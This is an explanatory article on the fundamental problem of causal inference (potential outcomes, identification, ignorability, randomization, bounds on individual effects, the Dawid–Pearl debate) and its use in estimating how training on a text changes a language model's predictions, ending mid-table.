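# The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and How Machine Learning Experiments Estimate Unobserved Outcomes

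## What is the fundamental problem of causal inference?

Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with the effects of causes, such as what a drug does to blood pressure or what a reading program does to test scores. An effect is a comparison between what happened and what would have happened without the cause. If a patient takes a drug and her blood pressure an hour later is 130, the drug's effect on her is the difference between 130 and what her blood pressure would have been at that time without the drug. Nobody can measure the second value, because she took the drug. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and much of their work is finding defensible substitutes for the missing measurement.

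The same problem arises when someone asks how a piece of training data affected a machine learning model. A language model may predict a certain text very well after training on it. Measuring how much the training contributed requires knowing how well the model would have predicted the text without it, and, as with the patient, that outcome is not observed.

### Units, treatments and potential outcomes

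The vocabulary comes from experiments. A unit is the thing that may receive a treatment, such as a patient, a pupil or a plot of land. The treatment is the cause under study, and the control is the alternative to it. Researchers have to specify the alternative, because the effect of aspirin on a headache depends on whether it is compared with no pill or with another painkiller. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) thought that general discussions of causation neglected this point, and he found no trace of it in David Hume's analysis of cause and effect.

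Each unit has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the value the outcome would take if the unit received the treatment, and Y(0) is the value it would take under the control. Imbens and Rubin, in their textbook on the subject, explain the word "potential": only one of the two will ever come about, the one that goes with the action somebody actually takes. The other is the counterfactual outcome. The effect of the treatment on the unit is the difference between them:

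Y(1) − Y(0)

The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who would live four more years with the standard treatment (Y(0) = 4) and one more year with a new surgery (Y(1) = 1). The surgery's effect on Joyce is therefore −3 years. If her doctors choose the standard treatment, they will see her live four years, but they will never learn that the surgery would have shortened her life by three.

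Defining a causal effect as the difference between two outcomes is a convention. *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* also allows ratios, and the choice can matter because a treatment's average effect may be positive in absolute terms but negative in percentage terms.

The definition also limits what can count as a cause. Both potential outcomes have to make sense for the same unit, so it must be possible for that unit to be exposed to the cause or not. Holland compared three explanations for why a student did well on an exam: she is a woman, she studied, or her teacher coached her. Coaching fits the definition because the teacher could have chosen not to coach her. In Holland's view, being a woman does not fit, because there is no second version of the same student to compare her with; the explanation only means that women did better on the exam than men. He left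 studying unresolved. Someone could stop a student from studying, but then the cause would be something done to her and no longer something she chose to do. Holland and the statistician Donald Rubin made the restriction into a motto, "no causation without manipulation", and Holland admitted that many people balk at it. Training data meets the restriction because whoever assembles a training set can include a given text or leave it out.

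### One column is always blank

The fundamental problem of causal inference, as Holland stated it, is that the effect of a treatment on any one unit is "impossible to observe", because we never see both its treated and its untreated outcome. Holland stressed the word "observe". His claim is only about what we can measure, so someone might still have good reasons to believe a particular value for the outcome that did not occur.

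He chose two examples because the impossibility is obvious in one and easy to miss in the other. In the first, the unit is a particular fourth grader. The treatment is a new year-long arithmetic program, the control is the standard program, and the outcome is a test score at the end of the year. The child spends the year in only one of the programs, so the score she would have got in the other can never be observed.

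In the second example, the unit is a room, the treatment is flicking the light switch, the control is leaving it alone, and the outcome is whether the light is on a moment later. When someone flicks the switch in a dark room and the light comes on, an observer sees only the outcome under treatment. Most people would say they also know the outcome under control, but they are inferring it from the darkness before the flick, and the inference is so safe that they do not notice making it. Holland then supposed that the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. In that case, the same observation is very weak evidence that the flick turned the light on.

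The table below shows the pattern with invented scores for four pupils in a study like Holland's. Column A is 1 for a pupil in the new program and 0 for a pupil in the standard one.

| Pupil | A | Y(1), score under new program | Y(0), score under standard program | Y(1) − Y(0) | Recorded score Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 78 | | | 78 |
| Chloe | 1 | 66 | | | 66 |
| Ben | 0 | | 71 | | 71 |
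| Dev | 0 | | 65 | | 65 |

Half of the potential outcomes are missing, and because every effect depends on two outcomes, one of which is always missing, no effect can be observed. Researchers can't fill these gaps with more data collection, as they might by telephoning people who skipped a survey question. Ana spent the year in the new program, so her score under the standard program that year can never be observed.

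The scores the school recorded are consistent with opposite effects of the new program. Suppose Ana and Chloe would have scored 74 and 62 under the standard program, and Ben and Dev would have scored 75 and 69 under the new one. Then the new program raises every pupil's score by 4 points. If instead Ana and Chloe would have scored 88 and 76 under the standard program, and Ben and Dev 61 and 55 under the new one, the new program lowers every pupil's score by 10 points.

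The link between the potential outcomes and the recorded one is a short formula, the observation rule:

Y = A·Y(1) + (1 − A)·Y(0)

For Ana, A is 1, so the rule gives 1 × 78 + 0 × Y(0), which is 78. Because Y(0) is multiplied by zero, Ana's recorded score would be 78 whether her missing score were 74, 88 or anything else. This is the fundamental problem in algebraic form. For Ben, A is 0, so Y(1) is multiplied by zero in the same way. Holland thought that confusing the recorded Y with Y(1) or Y(0) was a serious and common mistake.

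The rule contains an assumption that statisticians call consistency, which *Hard, harder, hardest* states in a discussion of clinical trials: the recorded outcome equals the potential outcome under the treatment the unit actually received. This requires the potential outcome under that treatment to be one definite number. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes how this requirement can fail. A treatment with a single name may come in several versions, and each version may affect the same person differently. If one teacher delivers the new arithmetic program with conviction and another reads it off the page, then Ana has two values of Y(1), and the table needs another column. Y(1) can also have more than one value because Ana's score depends on which program her friends are in, a complication studied in a separate literature.

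### How the idea took shape

The idea of assigning two outcomes to one unit dates back to a 1923 essay by the Polish mathematician Jerzy Neyman on comparing crop varieties in field trials. Dabrowska and Speed translated its central section into English as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman et al., 1990). Neyman imagined a field divided into equal plots and gave each plot an "unknown potential yield" for every variety, including those not sown there.

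He used urns, one for each variety, to describe what a farmer can learn. Each urn holds one ball per plot, marked with the yield of that variety on that plot. When someone draws a ball from one urn, the balls for the same plot vanish from all the others. Measuring what the first variety yields on plot 7 therefore makes it impossible to measure what the second variety would have yielded there.

Neyman's essay gives a formula for the variance of the difference between two varieties' average yields, which measures how far that difference might stray from the truth by chance. For a field of m plots, the formula adds the variances of the two averages and a third term, 2rσ₁σ₂/(m − 1). Here σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each variety's potential yield varies from plot to plot, and r is the correlation between the two varieties' potential yields on the same plot. Neyman could not estimate r directly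 because both yields can never be observed on the same plot. He therefore advised setting r to 1, its highest possible value, which may overstate the uncertainty but will not by itself understate it. He called this method inaccurate.

In *From urn models to box models*, Lin, Dudoit and colleagues (2024) point out that, on average, the usual formula for the uncertainty is right when the treatment adds the same amount to every unit's outcome and overstates the uncertainty when it does not. They also recommend a picture that is easier to understand than the urns, from a textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves. Each subject is a ticket in a box, marked with the subject's outcome under each of two treatments. The experimenter draws tickets for each treatment and can read only the outcome for the treatment assigned, while the other is hidden.

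For decades few people knew the essay, which existed only in Polish with a German summary. Lin and colleagues examined twelve statistics textbooks from the 1950s and found one that mentioned it, in a footnote. When Holland searched for early statements of the idea, the oldest explicit one he found was in a paper that Neyman read to the Royal Statistical Society in 1935.

The modern use of potential outcomes owes more to Rubin. Neyman's essay dealt with field experiments, while Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, also considered studies without random assignment. He concluded that researchers should randomize whenever they can, but that using carefully controlled nonrandomized data is reasonable and often necessary. Gelman (2017), in the encyclopedia article *Donald Rubin*, derives the whole framework from three papers Rubin wrote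 in the 1970s and treats Neyman's essay as an early precedent. Lin and colleagues credit Neyman with introducing the framework. The two accounts differ mostly over whether the invention was the notation or the general theory of causation built on it. Gelman argues persuasively that the framework took so long to develop because treating the two outcomes as separate variables was a conceptual leap, since at most one of them ever appears in the data. In 1986, Holland named the framework Rubin's model, while noting that Rubin would trace the ideas back to the statistician R. A. Fisher, and gave the fundamental problem its name.

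### Holland's two ways out

Holland thought causal knowledge was still possible even though no one can observe an effect. He described two general ways around the problem, which he called the scientific solution and the statistical solution.

The scientific solution is to assume that the missing outcome equals some other observation, which may come from the same unit at another time. People reason this way about the light switch, and Holland identified two assumptions in that reasoning. Temporal stability means that the room's response to an untouched switch is the same now as it was a minute ago. Causal transience means that leaving the switch alone and looking at the light a minute ago did not change the room in a way that affects what happens next. If both assumptions hold, one can apply the control, measure the outcome, apply the treatment, measure again, and subtract. The flickering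 light violates temporal stability. Causal transience fails for the fourth grader because a year in the standard program has taught her arithmetic, so she cannot start the new program as the pupil she was.

The substitute for the unobserved outcome may also come from a different unit. A chemist can heat one sample of a metal, leave another cold, and take the difference between them as the effect of the heat on either, provided the two samples are alike in every respect that matters. Holland called this assumption unit homogeneity. Laboratory scientists make it plausible by preparing their samples carefully so that they look identical, but Holland stressed that a scientist "can never be absolutely certain" of it.

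Much solid knowledge rests on this kind of reasoning. One classical test for whether a bacterium causes a disease is to inject a pure culture into a healthy animal and see whether the disease appears. Holland noted that this test, like the light switch, depends on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, in this case that the animal would have stayed well without the injection. The assumption goes unstated because nobody doubts it.

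The statistical solution gives up on the individual effect and asks for an average. Holland's average causal effect, now usually called the average treatment effect or ATE, is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a whole population. Writing E for a mean over the population, the rules of arithmetic allow a rearrangement:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The left side is a mean of individual effects, none of which anyone can observe. The right side is a difference between two means, and no unit has to contribute to both. Units that receive the treatment can provide information about the mean of Y(1), and units that receive the control can provide information about the mean of Y(0). Among the four pupils, those in the new program average 72 and those in the standard one average 68, a difference of 4 points. Whether 4 is close to the true average effect depends on how the pupils ended up in their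 programs. In the first story above, it is exactly right. In the second, the true effect is −10, and the comparison gets the direction wrong because Ana and Chloe were much stronger pupils to begin with.

Many people also want to know something other than the average effect. The average is useful to a state education director who has to choose one reading program for every first grader, which was Holland's example, but it may be useless to the parents of one child. Lin and colleagues quote a textbook case from Hodges and Lehmann, in which a drug speeds recovery by two months for half the patients and slows it by two months for the other half. The average effect is zero, and the important question is which patients belong to which half.

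In 1935, Fisher and Neyman argued over which effects an experiment should test. Fisher tested whether a treatment had no effect on any plot, while Neyman wanted to test whether it had no effect on average. Neyman called the question of single plots "uninteresting and academic" so long as the averages were equal. His preference has largely prevailed, partly for lack of an alternative. *Problem of causal inference* quotes several later authors who turn to averages, some explicitly because individual effects are so hard to estimate.

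A researcher can infer each individual's effect from the average effect by assuming that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. The researcher can partly check this assumption by dividing the population into groups, estimating the average effect in each, and comparing the estimates. If the estimates clearly differ, the assumption is false, but it may still be false if they agree, because effects can vary among individuals within each group.

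Most of the other assumptions are harder to check because they concern the blank cells of the table. Holland concluded that "what is impossible is causal inference without making untested assumptions". He valued writing down potential outcomes because it forces researchers to state their assumptions, which others can then debate and sometimes partly test.

### The missing outcome of a trained model

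A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training sets these numbers. The training program works through the data in batches of texts. For each batch, it computes how well the model predicts the texts, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would make those texts more probable. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. A checkpoint's score on a text is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. A score nearer to zero means a better prediction. The difference between two log-probabilities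 is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so when log-probability is the outcome, the difference and the ratio carry the same information.

Developers also exclude some texts from training. They use these held-out data to measure how well the model predicts text in general, not just the texts it trained on. Memorization is, loosely, what a model retains of a particular training text beyond what it has learned about language in general. In the extreme case, the model can reproduce the text word for word. Membership inference is the attempt to judge from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training set (a member) or not (a non-member).

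Now let the unit be a text, the treatment be training on it, and the outcome be the log-probability the finished model gives it. Suppose two texts in the training set have the same high score. One is a list of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the other is a page from a private diary. The model would probably have predicted the list almost as well without that copy, because the pattern is easy and other texts contain it. The diary page's high score suggests that the model memorized it. Any difference between the two cases is in Y(0), the score each text would have received if the model had never trained on it. For every text in the training set, we observe Y(1) but not Y(0). Held-out texts do have recorded values of Y(0), but those texts may be easier or harder to predict. Membership inference has the same problem, because a high score is suspicious only in comparison with what it would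 have been without training on that text.

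## When can a comparison group stand in for the missing outcome?

Held-out texts are the obvious comparison group for the texts a model trained on. This comparison can be very good or badly wrong, and statisticians divide their work to show what could make it wrong.

Researchers first define the estimand, the exact quantity they want to know, such as the average effect of training over every text in a collection. Because the estimand includes potential outcomes that nobody recorded, they must then show that, under stated assumptions, it equals something computable from recorded data alone. This step is called identification. Finally, they choose an estimator, a procedure that uses a finite sample to approximate the estimand.

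*A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) points out that classical statistics often skips the middle step, identification, because a random sample automatically identifies a quantity like a population mean. In causal work identification can fail, and a larger sample does not help. The school in the last section could not have learned which of the two stories about its program was true even with a million pupils instead of four. In 1953 the statistician Harold Dorn asked planners of nonexperimental studies how they would run their study if they could do it as a controlled experiment, and Ding recommends asking the same question.

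### What the raw difference contains

While the ATE is a mean over the whole population, the average effect on the treated (ATT) covers only the units that received the treatment:

ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1]

The vertical bar means "among units with". A developer deciding whether to train on a whole collection wants the ATE over that collection. Someone asking what training did to the texts already in the training set wants the ATT.

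The ATT and the ATE can even have opposite signs. Ding simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment lowers the outcome by about 0.5 on average (higher is better). If a perfect doctor treats only the patients it will not harm, the ATT is positive, at roughly 0.6, although the ATE is negative. The treated patients end up 2.17 above the untreated ones on average. This difference far exceeds the ATT because, in this simulation, the patients who gain from the treatment would have done better than the others even without it. If the doctor instead flips a coin for each patient, the difference is −0.55, close to the ATE.

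A short derivation separates the two parts. Holland called the raw difference between the recorded group means the prima facie causal effect. By the observation rule, the recorded outcomes are Y(1) for treated units and Y(0) for untreated ones:

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]

Now subtract and add E[Y(0) | A = 1], the mean outcome the treated units would have had without the treatment. The right-hand side becomes

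{E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 1]} + {E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]}

The first pair of braces contains the ATT, and the second contains the selection bias, which is the difference there would have been between the groups' average outcomes if nobody had received the treatment. Both include E[Y(0) | A = 1], which nobody observes, so the data give their sum but not the two parts separately. In the second story about the four pupils, the raw difference of 4 was an effect of −10 plus a selection bias of 14. The program had the same effect on every pupil in that story, but Holland noted that a constant effect does not remove the bias.

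In an invented example, a collection has eight texts, some easy and some hard. The developer has trained a model on three of the easy texts and one of the hard ones. The outcome is the log-probability the model gives each text.

| Kind of text | Number | Trained on | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 4 | 1 | −4 | −3 | 1.0 |

The trained texts score −1.5, −1.5, −1.5 and −3, a mean of −1.875. The untrained texts score −2, −4, −4 and −4, a mean of −3.5. The raw difference is 1.625, although training raises no text's score by more than 1. The ATT is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/4, or 0.625, and the ATE is 0.75. The raw difference exceeds the ATT by 1.0, which is the selection bias. Most of the trained texts were easy, so even without training they would have averaged −2.5, compared with −3.5 for the others.

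Comparing like with like removes the bias. Among the easy texts, the trained ones score 0.5 higher than the untrained one, and among the hard texts the difference is 1. Easy and hard texts each make up half of the collection, so weighting the two differences equally gives 0.75, the ATE. Among the trained texts the shares are three quarters and one quarter, and those weights give 0.625, the ATT. With X for the kind of text and P for a share of the collection, the calculation for the ATE is

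ATE = Σₓ P(X = x) · {E[Y | A = 1, X = x] − E[Y | A = 0, X = x]}

Every quantity on the right comes from recorded data, so this formula is an identification result. (Inverse probability weighting, which a later section explains, reaches the same value by another route.)

### The assumptions behind the formula

The formula needs four assumptions. They hold for the eight texts because the example says so, and real data can violate any of them.

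Under consistency, introduced in the last section, a trained text's recorded score counts as its Y(1). But "training on a text" can come in several versions, like the arithmetic program with its two teachers. A model may train on a text once or fifty times, early in training or in the last batch. If the three easy texts differ in these ways, their mean score mixes the effects of different treatments, and the researcher needs to define the treatment more narrowly.

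The no-interference assumption is that one unit's treatment does not change another unit's outcome. Flu shots violate it, since a person whose friends get vaccinated is less likely to catch the flu. Suppose the untrained easy text among the eight is a near copy of a trained one. Its score would rise from −2 toward −1.5 although the model never trained on it, and the comparison among easy texts would understate the effect. In 1980, Rubin named the combination of consistency and no interference the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). A developer can form 256 different training sets from eight texts, and without SUTVA each text could have a different potential outcome for every set. SUTVA reduces these to two per text, one if the model trains on it and one if it does not. A later section considers whether the assumption is believable when all texts adjust the same parameters.

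Ignorability is the assumption that deals with selection bias:

{Y(1), Y(0)} ⊥ A | X

The symbol ⊥ stands for independence, so under ignorability, knowing which texts the developer trained on gives no information about their potential outcomes among texts with the same X. Epidemiologists call this unconfoundedness, and many social scientists call it selection on observables. Averages require only a weaker condition, that the potential outcomes have equal means in the two groups at each value of X. For the ATT, only the means of Y(0) have to match. Ignorability fails when something outside X affects both the treatment and the outcome. If nobody had labeled the texts as easy or hard, a researcher would have had only the misleading 1.625.

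Overlap requires every kind of unit to have some chance of each treatment:

0 < P(A = 1 | X = x) < 1

If the developer had trained on all four easy texts and none of the hard ones, there would be no untrained easy texts to compare with, and the formula would include the mean of an empty group. Researchers often drop the kinds of units that lack a counterpart. Ding warns that this changes the population and therefore the estimand.

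Recording more about each text makes ignorability more plausible, because texts with the same description are more likely to be comparable. It also makes overlap harder to achieve, because fewer texts share a description. In the extreme case, a filter keeps every web page scoring above some cutoff and discards the rest. The score completely determines which pages are kept, so ignorability holds automatically given the score, but overlap fails because no score has both kept and discarded pages. Researchers then have to compare pages just above the cutoff with pages just below it, a design called regression discontinuity.

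### Which characteristics to hold constant

Ignorability can also be stated with a causal graph, which shows variables as points and direct influences as arrows. For the eight texts, arrows run from X to A, from X to Y and from A to Y. The path A ← X → Y creates an association between training and score that training does not cause. Under the back-door criterion of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, ignorability given X holds if X blocks every path between A and Y that begins with an arrow into A, and if X includes nothing that the treatment affects. An unrecorded variable with arrows into both A and Y leaves such a path open.

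The graphs also settle whether researchers should adjust for everything recorded before the treatment, a question on which experts have disagreed. Ding quotes Rubin and the statistician Paul Rosenbaum in favor. Pearl objected with a counterexample, which can be put in terms of web pages. Suppose a page ranks high on some list either because many sites link to it or because its prose is plain, and these two traits are unrelated. Developers are more likely to train on pages with many links, and plain prose is easier to predict. Trained and untrained pages are then comparable without adjustment. Among pages of equal rank, however, those with many links tend to have less plain prose, so holding rank constant makes the trained pages look harder to predict than the untrained ones. Ding simulated this pattern with a million units and a true effect of zero. The unadjusted estimate was 0.002 and the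 adjusted one was −0.42.

Pearl's example requires a particular arrangement of causes. Omitting a common cause is a more familiar danger, and a study of job training shows how large the error can be. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde compared the results of a randomized experiment with those of nonexperimental methods. In Ding's reanalysis, the experiment gives an effect of about $1,794 on yearly earnings. With a nonrandomized comparison group, the raw difference is −$8,506. One regression that adjusts for background characteristics gives $1,068, and a more flexible one gives −$4,266. Matching each trainee to a similar person outside the program gives $1,748, close to the experimental figure.

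The matched groups were similar on the recorded characteristics, which is a reason to trust the estimate from them more than the others. The groups might still have differed on something unrecorded, and only the experiment showed that this mattered little here. The two regressions used the same data and the same list of characteristics, so the gap of more than $5,000 between their results is a problem of estimation and would have arisen even if ignorability held perfectly.

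### Why randomization works

Random assignment makes ignorability true by design. Suppose the developer draws four of the eight titles from a hat and trains on those texts. The draw does not depend on how easy a text is or on any other trait, recorded or not. The treatment is therefore independent of both potential outcomes, the expected selection bias is zero, and the raw difference estimates the ATE. Overlap also holds, because every text has the same chance of selection. Random assignment does not, however, prevent interference or make a vague treatment precise.

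The guarantee applies to the procedure and not to each draw. There are 70 ways to choose four texts out of eight:

| Easy texts among the four drawn | Number of draws | Raw difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 16 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 16 | 1.625 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

The average over all 70 draws is 0.75, the ATE. But 16 of the draws give the same misleading estimate of 1.625 as before, and 17 make training look harmful. With eight thousand texts, the easy and hard ones would nearly always be split almost evenly between the groups. Randomization replaces an error of unknown size with a chance error. Researchers can calculate the likely size of this chance error, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

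Without randomization, ignorability is a claim about unobserved outcomes. For the easy texts, it requires the trained texts to have the same mean Y(0) as the untrained one. The untrained text has a recorded Y(0) of −2, but the trained texts have none. Other websites may quote the trained texts so often that they would have scored −1.6 without training. The effect of training on them would then be 0.1 instead of 0.5, but every recorded score would be the same. No amount of observational data can therefore prove ignorability.

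Data can still cast doubt on ignorability, for example by showing an "effect" where there should be none. Ding describes observational studies that found remarkably large reductions in hospital stays and deaths among elderly people vaccinated against flu. In 2006 Jackson and colleagues examined the weeks after fall vaccination but before influenza began to circulate. The apparent benefit was even larger then, when the vaccine could have done little, so the vaccinated people had probably been healthier to begin with. If the check had found no such difference, ignorability would have been more believable but still unproven. Some designs replace ignorability with a different assumption, such as parallel trends, which a later section covers, but that assumption also concerns unobserved outcomes.

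An example with a yes-or-no outcome shows how much the assumption contributes. Suppose a model sees the opening of each text and tries to complete it. The developer trained it on half of a very large collection, and it correctly completes 60% of the trained texts and 40% of the untrained ones. If we know nothing about how the developer chose the texts, the model might have completed anywhere from none to all of the untrained texts correctly after training on them, so the mean of Y(1) is between 30% and 80%. By the same reasoning, the mean of Y(0) is between 20% and 70%, so the ATE could be anywhere from −40 to +60 percentage points. Such a range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, according to *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015). If the developer chose the texts by lottery, the ATE is the difference between the two completion rates, which is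 20 points.

### What stays unknown after a perfect trial

Suppose the developer did use a lottery, SUTVA holds, and the collection is so large that chance error is negligible. One might still ask for what share of the texts training made the difference, in the sense that the model completes the text correctly if it trained on it and fails otherwise. It is tempting to answer 20%. Yet the trial is equally compatible with both of these columns, and with many cases between them:

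| The model completes the text correctly | Smallest share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| With or without training | 40% | 0% |
| Only with training | 20% | 60% |
| Only without training | 0% | 40% |
| Never | 40% | 0% |

In both columns, 60% of the texts succeed with training and 40% succeed without it. In the last column, training helps 60% of the texts and causes the other 40% to fail. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) gives the general formula. If p₁ is the success rate with treatment and p₀ the rate without it, the share that benefits is at least p₁ − p₀ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀. Here, that share is between 20% and 60%.

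The trial shows how Y(1) and Y(0) are each distributed over the collection, but not which values belong to the same unit. The ATE depends only on the two separate distributions, while the share of units that benefit depends on how the values are paired. *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020) explains that random assignment does not identify this share, because each unit still shows only one of its two outcomes. People commonly misunderstand this point, according to *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023).

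Outcomes on a numerical scale raise the same problem. Without the easy and hard labels, a perfect trial on the eight texts would show that half score −2 and half −4 without training, and half score −1.5 and half −3 with it. If the texts that score −2 without training score −1.5 with it, the effects are 0.5 and 1, which are the true values. If they score −3 instead, the effects are −1 and 2.5, which also average 0.75, but training harms half the texts. For such outcomes, *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) derives the best possible limits on the distribution of individual effects, correcting limits that econometricians published in 2010.

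Information about the units can greatly narrow the range. Suppose half of the texts in the large collection are easy, and the model completes 90% of these with training and 75% without. For the hard half, the rates are 30% and 5%. The overall rates are still 60% and 40%. But training can have made the difference for at most 25% of the easy texts and 30% of the hard ones, so the upper limit for the whole collection falls from 60% to 27.5%.

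The range shrinks to a single value when one of the success rates is 0% or 100%. Dawid and Senn call this very unusual, and in medicine it is, but it is easier to arrange with texts. If the text is a long string of random digits, a model that never trained on it or on a copy has practically no chance of completing it, so nearly every correct completion is due to training.

Otherwise, a single answer requires a further assumption. One candidate is monotonicity, which here means that training on a text never stops the model from completing it. The share is then exactly 20%. The trial cannot confirm this assumption, even if it seems plausible.

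### Dawid's objection

Some statisticians think science should do without any number that even a perfect trial cannot supply. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, argued that we can never observe counterfactual outcomes or check our assumptions about them, even though our conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He also thought counterfactuals were unnecessary for judging the likely effects of an action. He relied on a principle he called Jeffreys's Law, that models no observation can tell apart should lead to the same inferences. The two columns of the last table violate this principle, since both fit every possible result of the trial but they give different answers, 20% and 60%. Dawid called the full table of potential outcomes, with both columns filled in, a "metaphysical array".

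Dawid illustrated the objection with two questions about aspirin. "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?" calls for two forecasts, one for each choice, and both can be checked against experience. "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" depends on what would have happened without the aspirin. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2021), Dawid recasts causal inference as "assisted decision-making", in which outside data help someone choose among actions.

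There is a strong case that choosing among actions doesn't require knowing how many people each one would help or harm. Dawid and Senn describe patients of whom 49% recover with a treatment and 21% without it. The treatment benefits between 28% and 49% of them and harms up to 21%, but knowing the exact figures would not change what a doctor should do. If nothing distinguishes the patients beforehand, 49% recover when all are treated, and withholding the treatment from some to avoid harm would mean fewer recoveries.

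But people also ask the second kind of question. Someone who sees a model complete a passage from its training set may ask whether training on the passage is the reason. In the trial above, training was the reason for between a third and all of the model's correct completions of trained texts. In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, a reply published with Dawid's article, Pearl (2000) challenged him to even express such a question without counterfactuals. Pearl also showed that under random assignment and monotonicity, the share of successes due to treatment is the average effect divided by the success rate with treatment, which here is 20/60, or one third.

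Pearl argued that such claims can be tested against evidence. Ohm's law describes the voltage that would have appeared across a resistor at currents nobody applied, and physicists do not consider it metaphysics. He argued that the aspirin question amounts to a prediction that people whom aspirin helped once will benefit more than average the next time, which researchers can test by following the same people through many headaches. The test assumes that people stay the same between headaches, which is similar to the stability Holland required for the light switch. That may be reasonable for aspirin, but researchers cannot test Joyce's surgery this way because it cannot be repeated.

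Pearl's broader complaint was that empiricism should require testable questions but allow the theory used to answer them to contain unobservable parts, just as arithmetic uses negative numbers although nobody has seen a negative quantity of anything. He added that researchers could have derived the main results of the previous two decades without counterfactuals, but had not.

The two sides have since moved somewhat closer. In *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, Richardson and Robins (2023) welcomed Dawid's later theory, which includes a variable for the treatment a person would be inclined to take, and saw this as a link to potential outcomes. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid said that many problems have essentially identical answers with or without counterfactuals, and admitted, "I haven't been able to escape counterfactuals,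 which annoys me." Dawid considered it unwarranted to assume, as Pearl's account does, that every outcome is fully determined once all background conditions are fixed. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) tries to address this objection by defining counterfactuals for models in which some chance remains.

In his reply, Ding partly agrees with Dawid. He writes that claims about how the two potential outcomes pair up are metaphysical, but claims about each outcome's own distribution are not, because data can refute them. The limits in the example follow from those separate distributions, so the evidence partly constrains individual effects too. The trial refutes the claim that training made the difference for 10% of the texts, or for 70%, but it cannot show whether the share is 25% or 55%.

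## What exactly is the effect of training on a text?

A patient in a simple trial either takes the drug or does not. A training program can use a text at any of thousands of steps, and developers can measure the result at any checkpoint. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, adapted the notation of potential outcomes to this situation. The unit is still a text, but the treatment is now training on it at step g, where a step is one update of the parameters using one batch. Write Y_c(g) for the log-probability that the checkpoint saved after step c then gives the text, and Y_c(∞) for its log-probability if the model never trains on the text. The effect is

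Y_c(g) − Y_c(∞)

and Lesci and colleagues call it counterfactual memorization. In a run of 1,000 steps that uses each text at most once, a text has 1,001 potential outcomes at the final checkpoint, one for each step and one for "never". The developer sees one of them.

The effect of training on a text depends on when it is measured. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes twin training runs that differed only in one row of one batch, where the experimenters placed a 194-token passage. The twins' parameters were bit-for-bit identical up to step 199, and training was deterministic afterwards, so any later difference came from that row. The effect had decayed by the final checkpoint, after another 9,335 steps, so measurements taken right after the passage and at the end of the run give different but correct answers.

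The measured effect also depends on the choice of outcome. Some researchers use accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is right. If training raises a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.95, its log-probability rises but accuracy stays the same, because the token was already the top guess.

### What "not trained on it" can mean

Y_c(∞) is still ambiguous, because a run that skips the text has to do something else at step g. Suppose a model trains on a page from a private diary at step 900 of 1,000, and the finished model gives the page a log-probability of −40. With invented numbers, three alternatives might look like this:

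| What the developer does instead | Final score of the page | Effect of training on it at step 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the page | −100 | 60 |
| Replaces it with another page of the diary | −85 | 45 |
| Moves it to step 100 | −70 | 30 |

The diary's owner wants to know what would have happened if the developer had left the page out, which probably means deleting it from the training data. Deletion can itself be done in two ways. The developer can leave one batch a text smaller than the others, or move every later text up a place, which slightly changes all the later batches.

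Replacement keeps the batches intact, but the substitute may also affect the score. Here the other diary page teaches the model something about the writer's habits, which changes the score by 15, so the measured effect is 45 instead of 60. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) uses this kind of control. The experimenters repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2, an open language model from the research institute AI2, using the same data in the same order except where they substituted their own documents. AI2's released model is the control. The comparison gives the effect of training on an inserted document instead of the text it replaced.

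When the developer moves the page, both runs train on it, so the difference of 30 measures only the effect of timing. That is the relevant number for a developer who will use the page anyway and can choose when. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) makes the related point that removing a data point from an early step can have quite a different effect from removing it from a late one, because the model is in a different state each time.

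*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains that when a system learns from the results of its own actions, removing one training item can change which data the system encounters later. The researcher therefore has to say whether the comparison keeps the later data fixed or lets them change along with the learner.

### One text, one batch or one recipe

Researchers have used "memorization" for three different estimands, even when they agree that the control is deleting the text from the training data. In this invented table, each number is the effect of training on one text in one run. The runs use the same architecture, data and settings, but start from different random parameters and shuffle the texts differently. The developer released the model from run 1, in which all three texts happened to be in the same batch.

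| Text | Run 1 (released) | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean over runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
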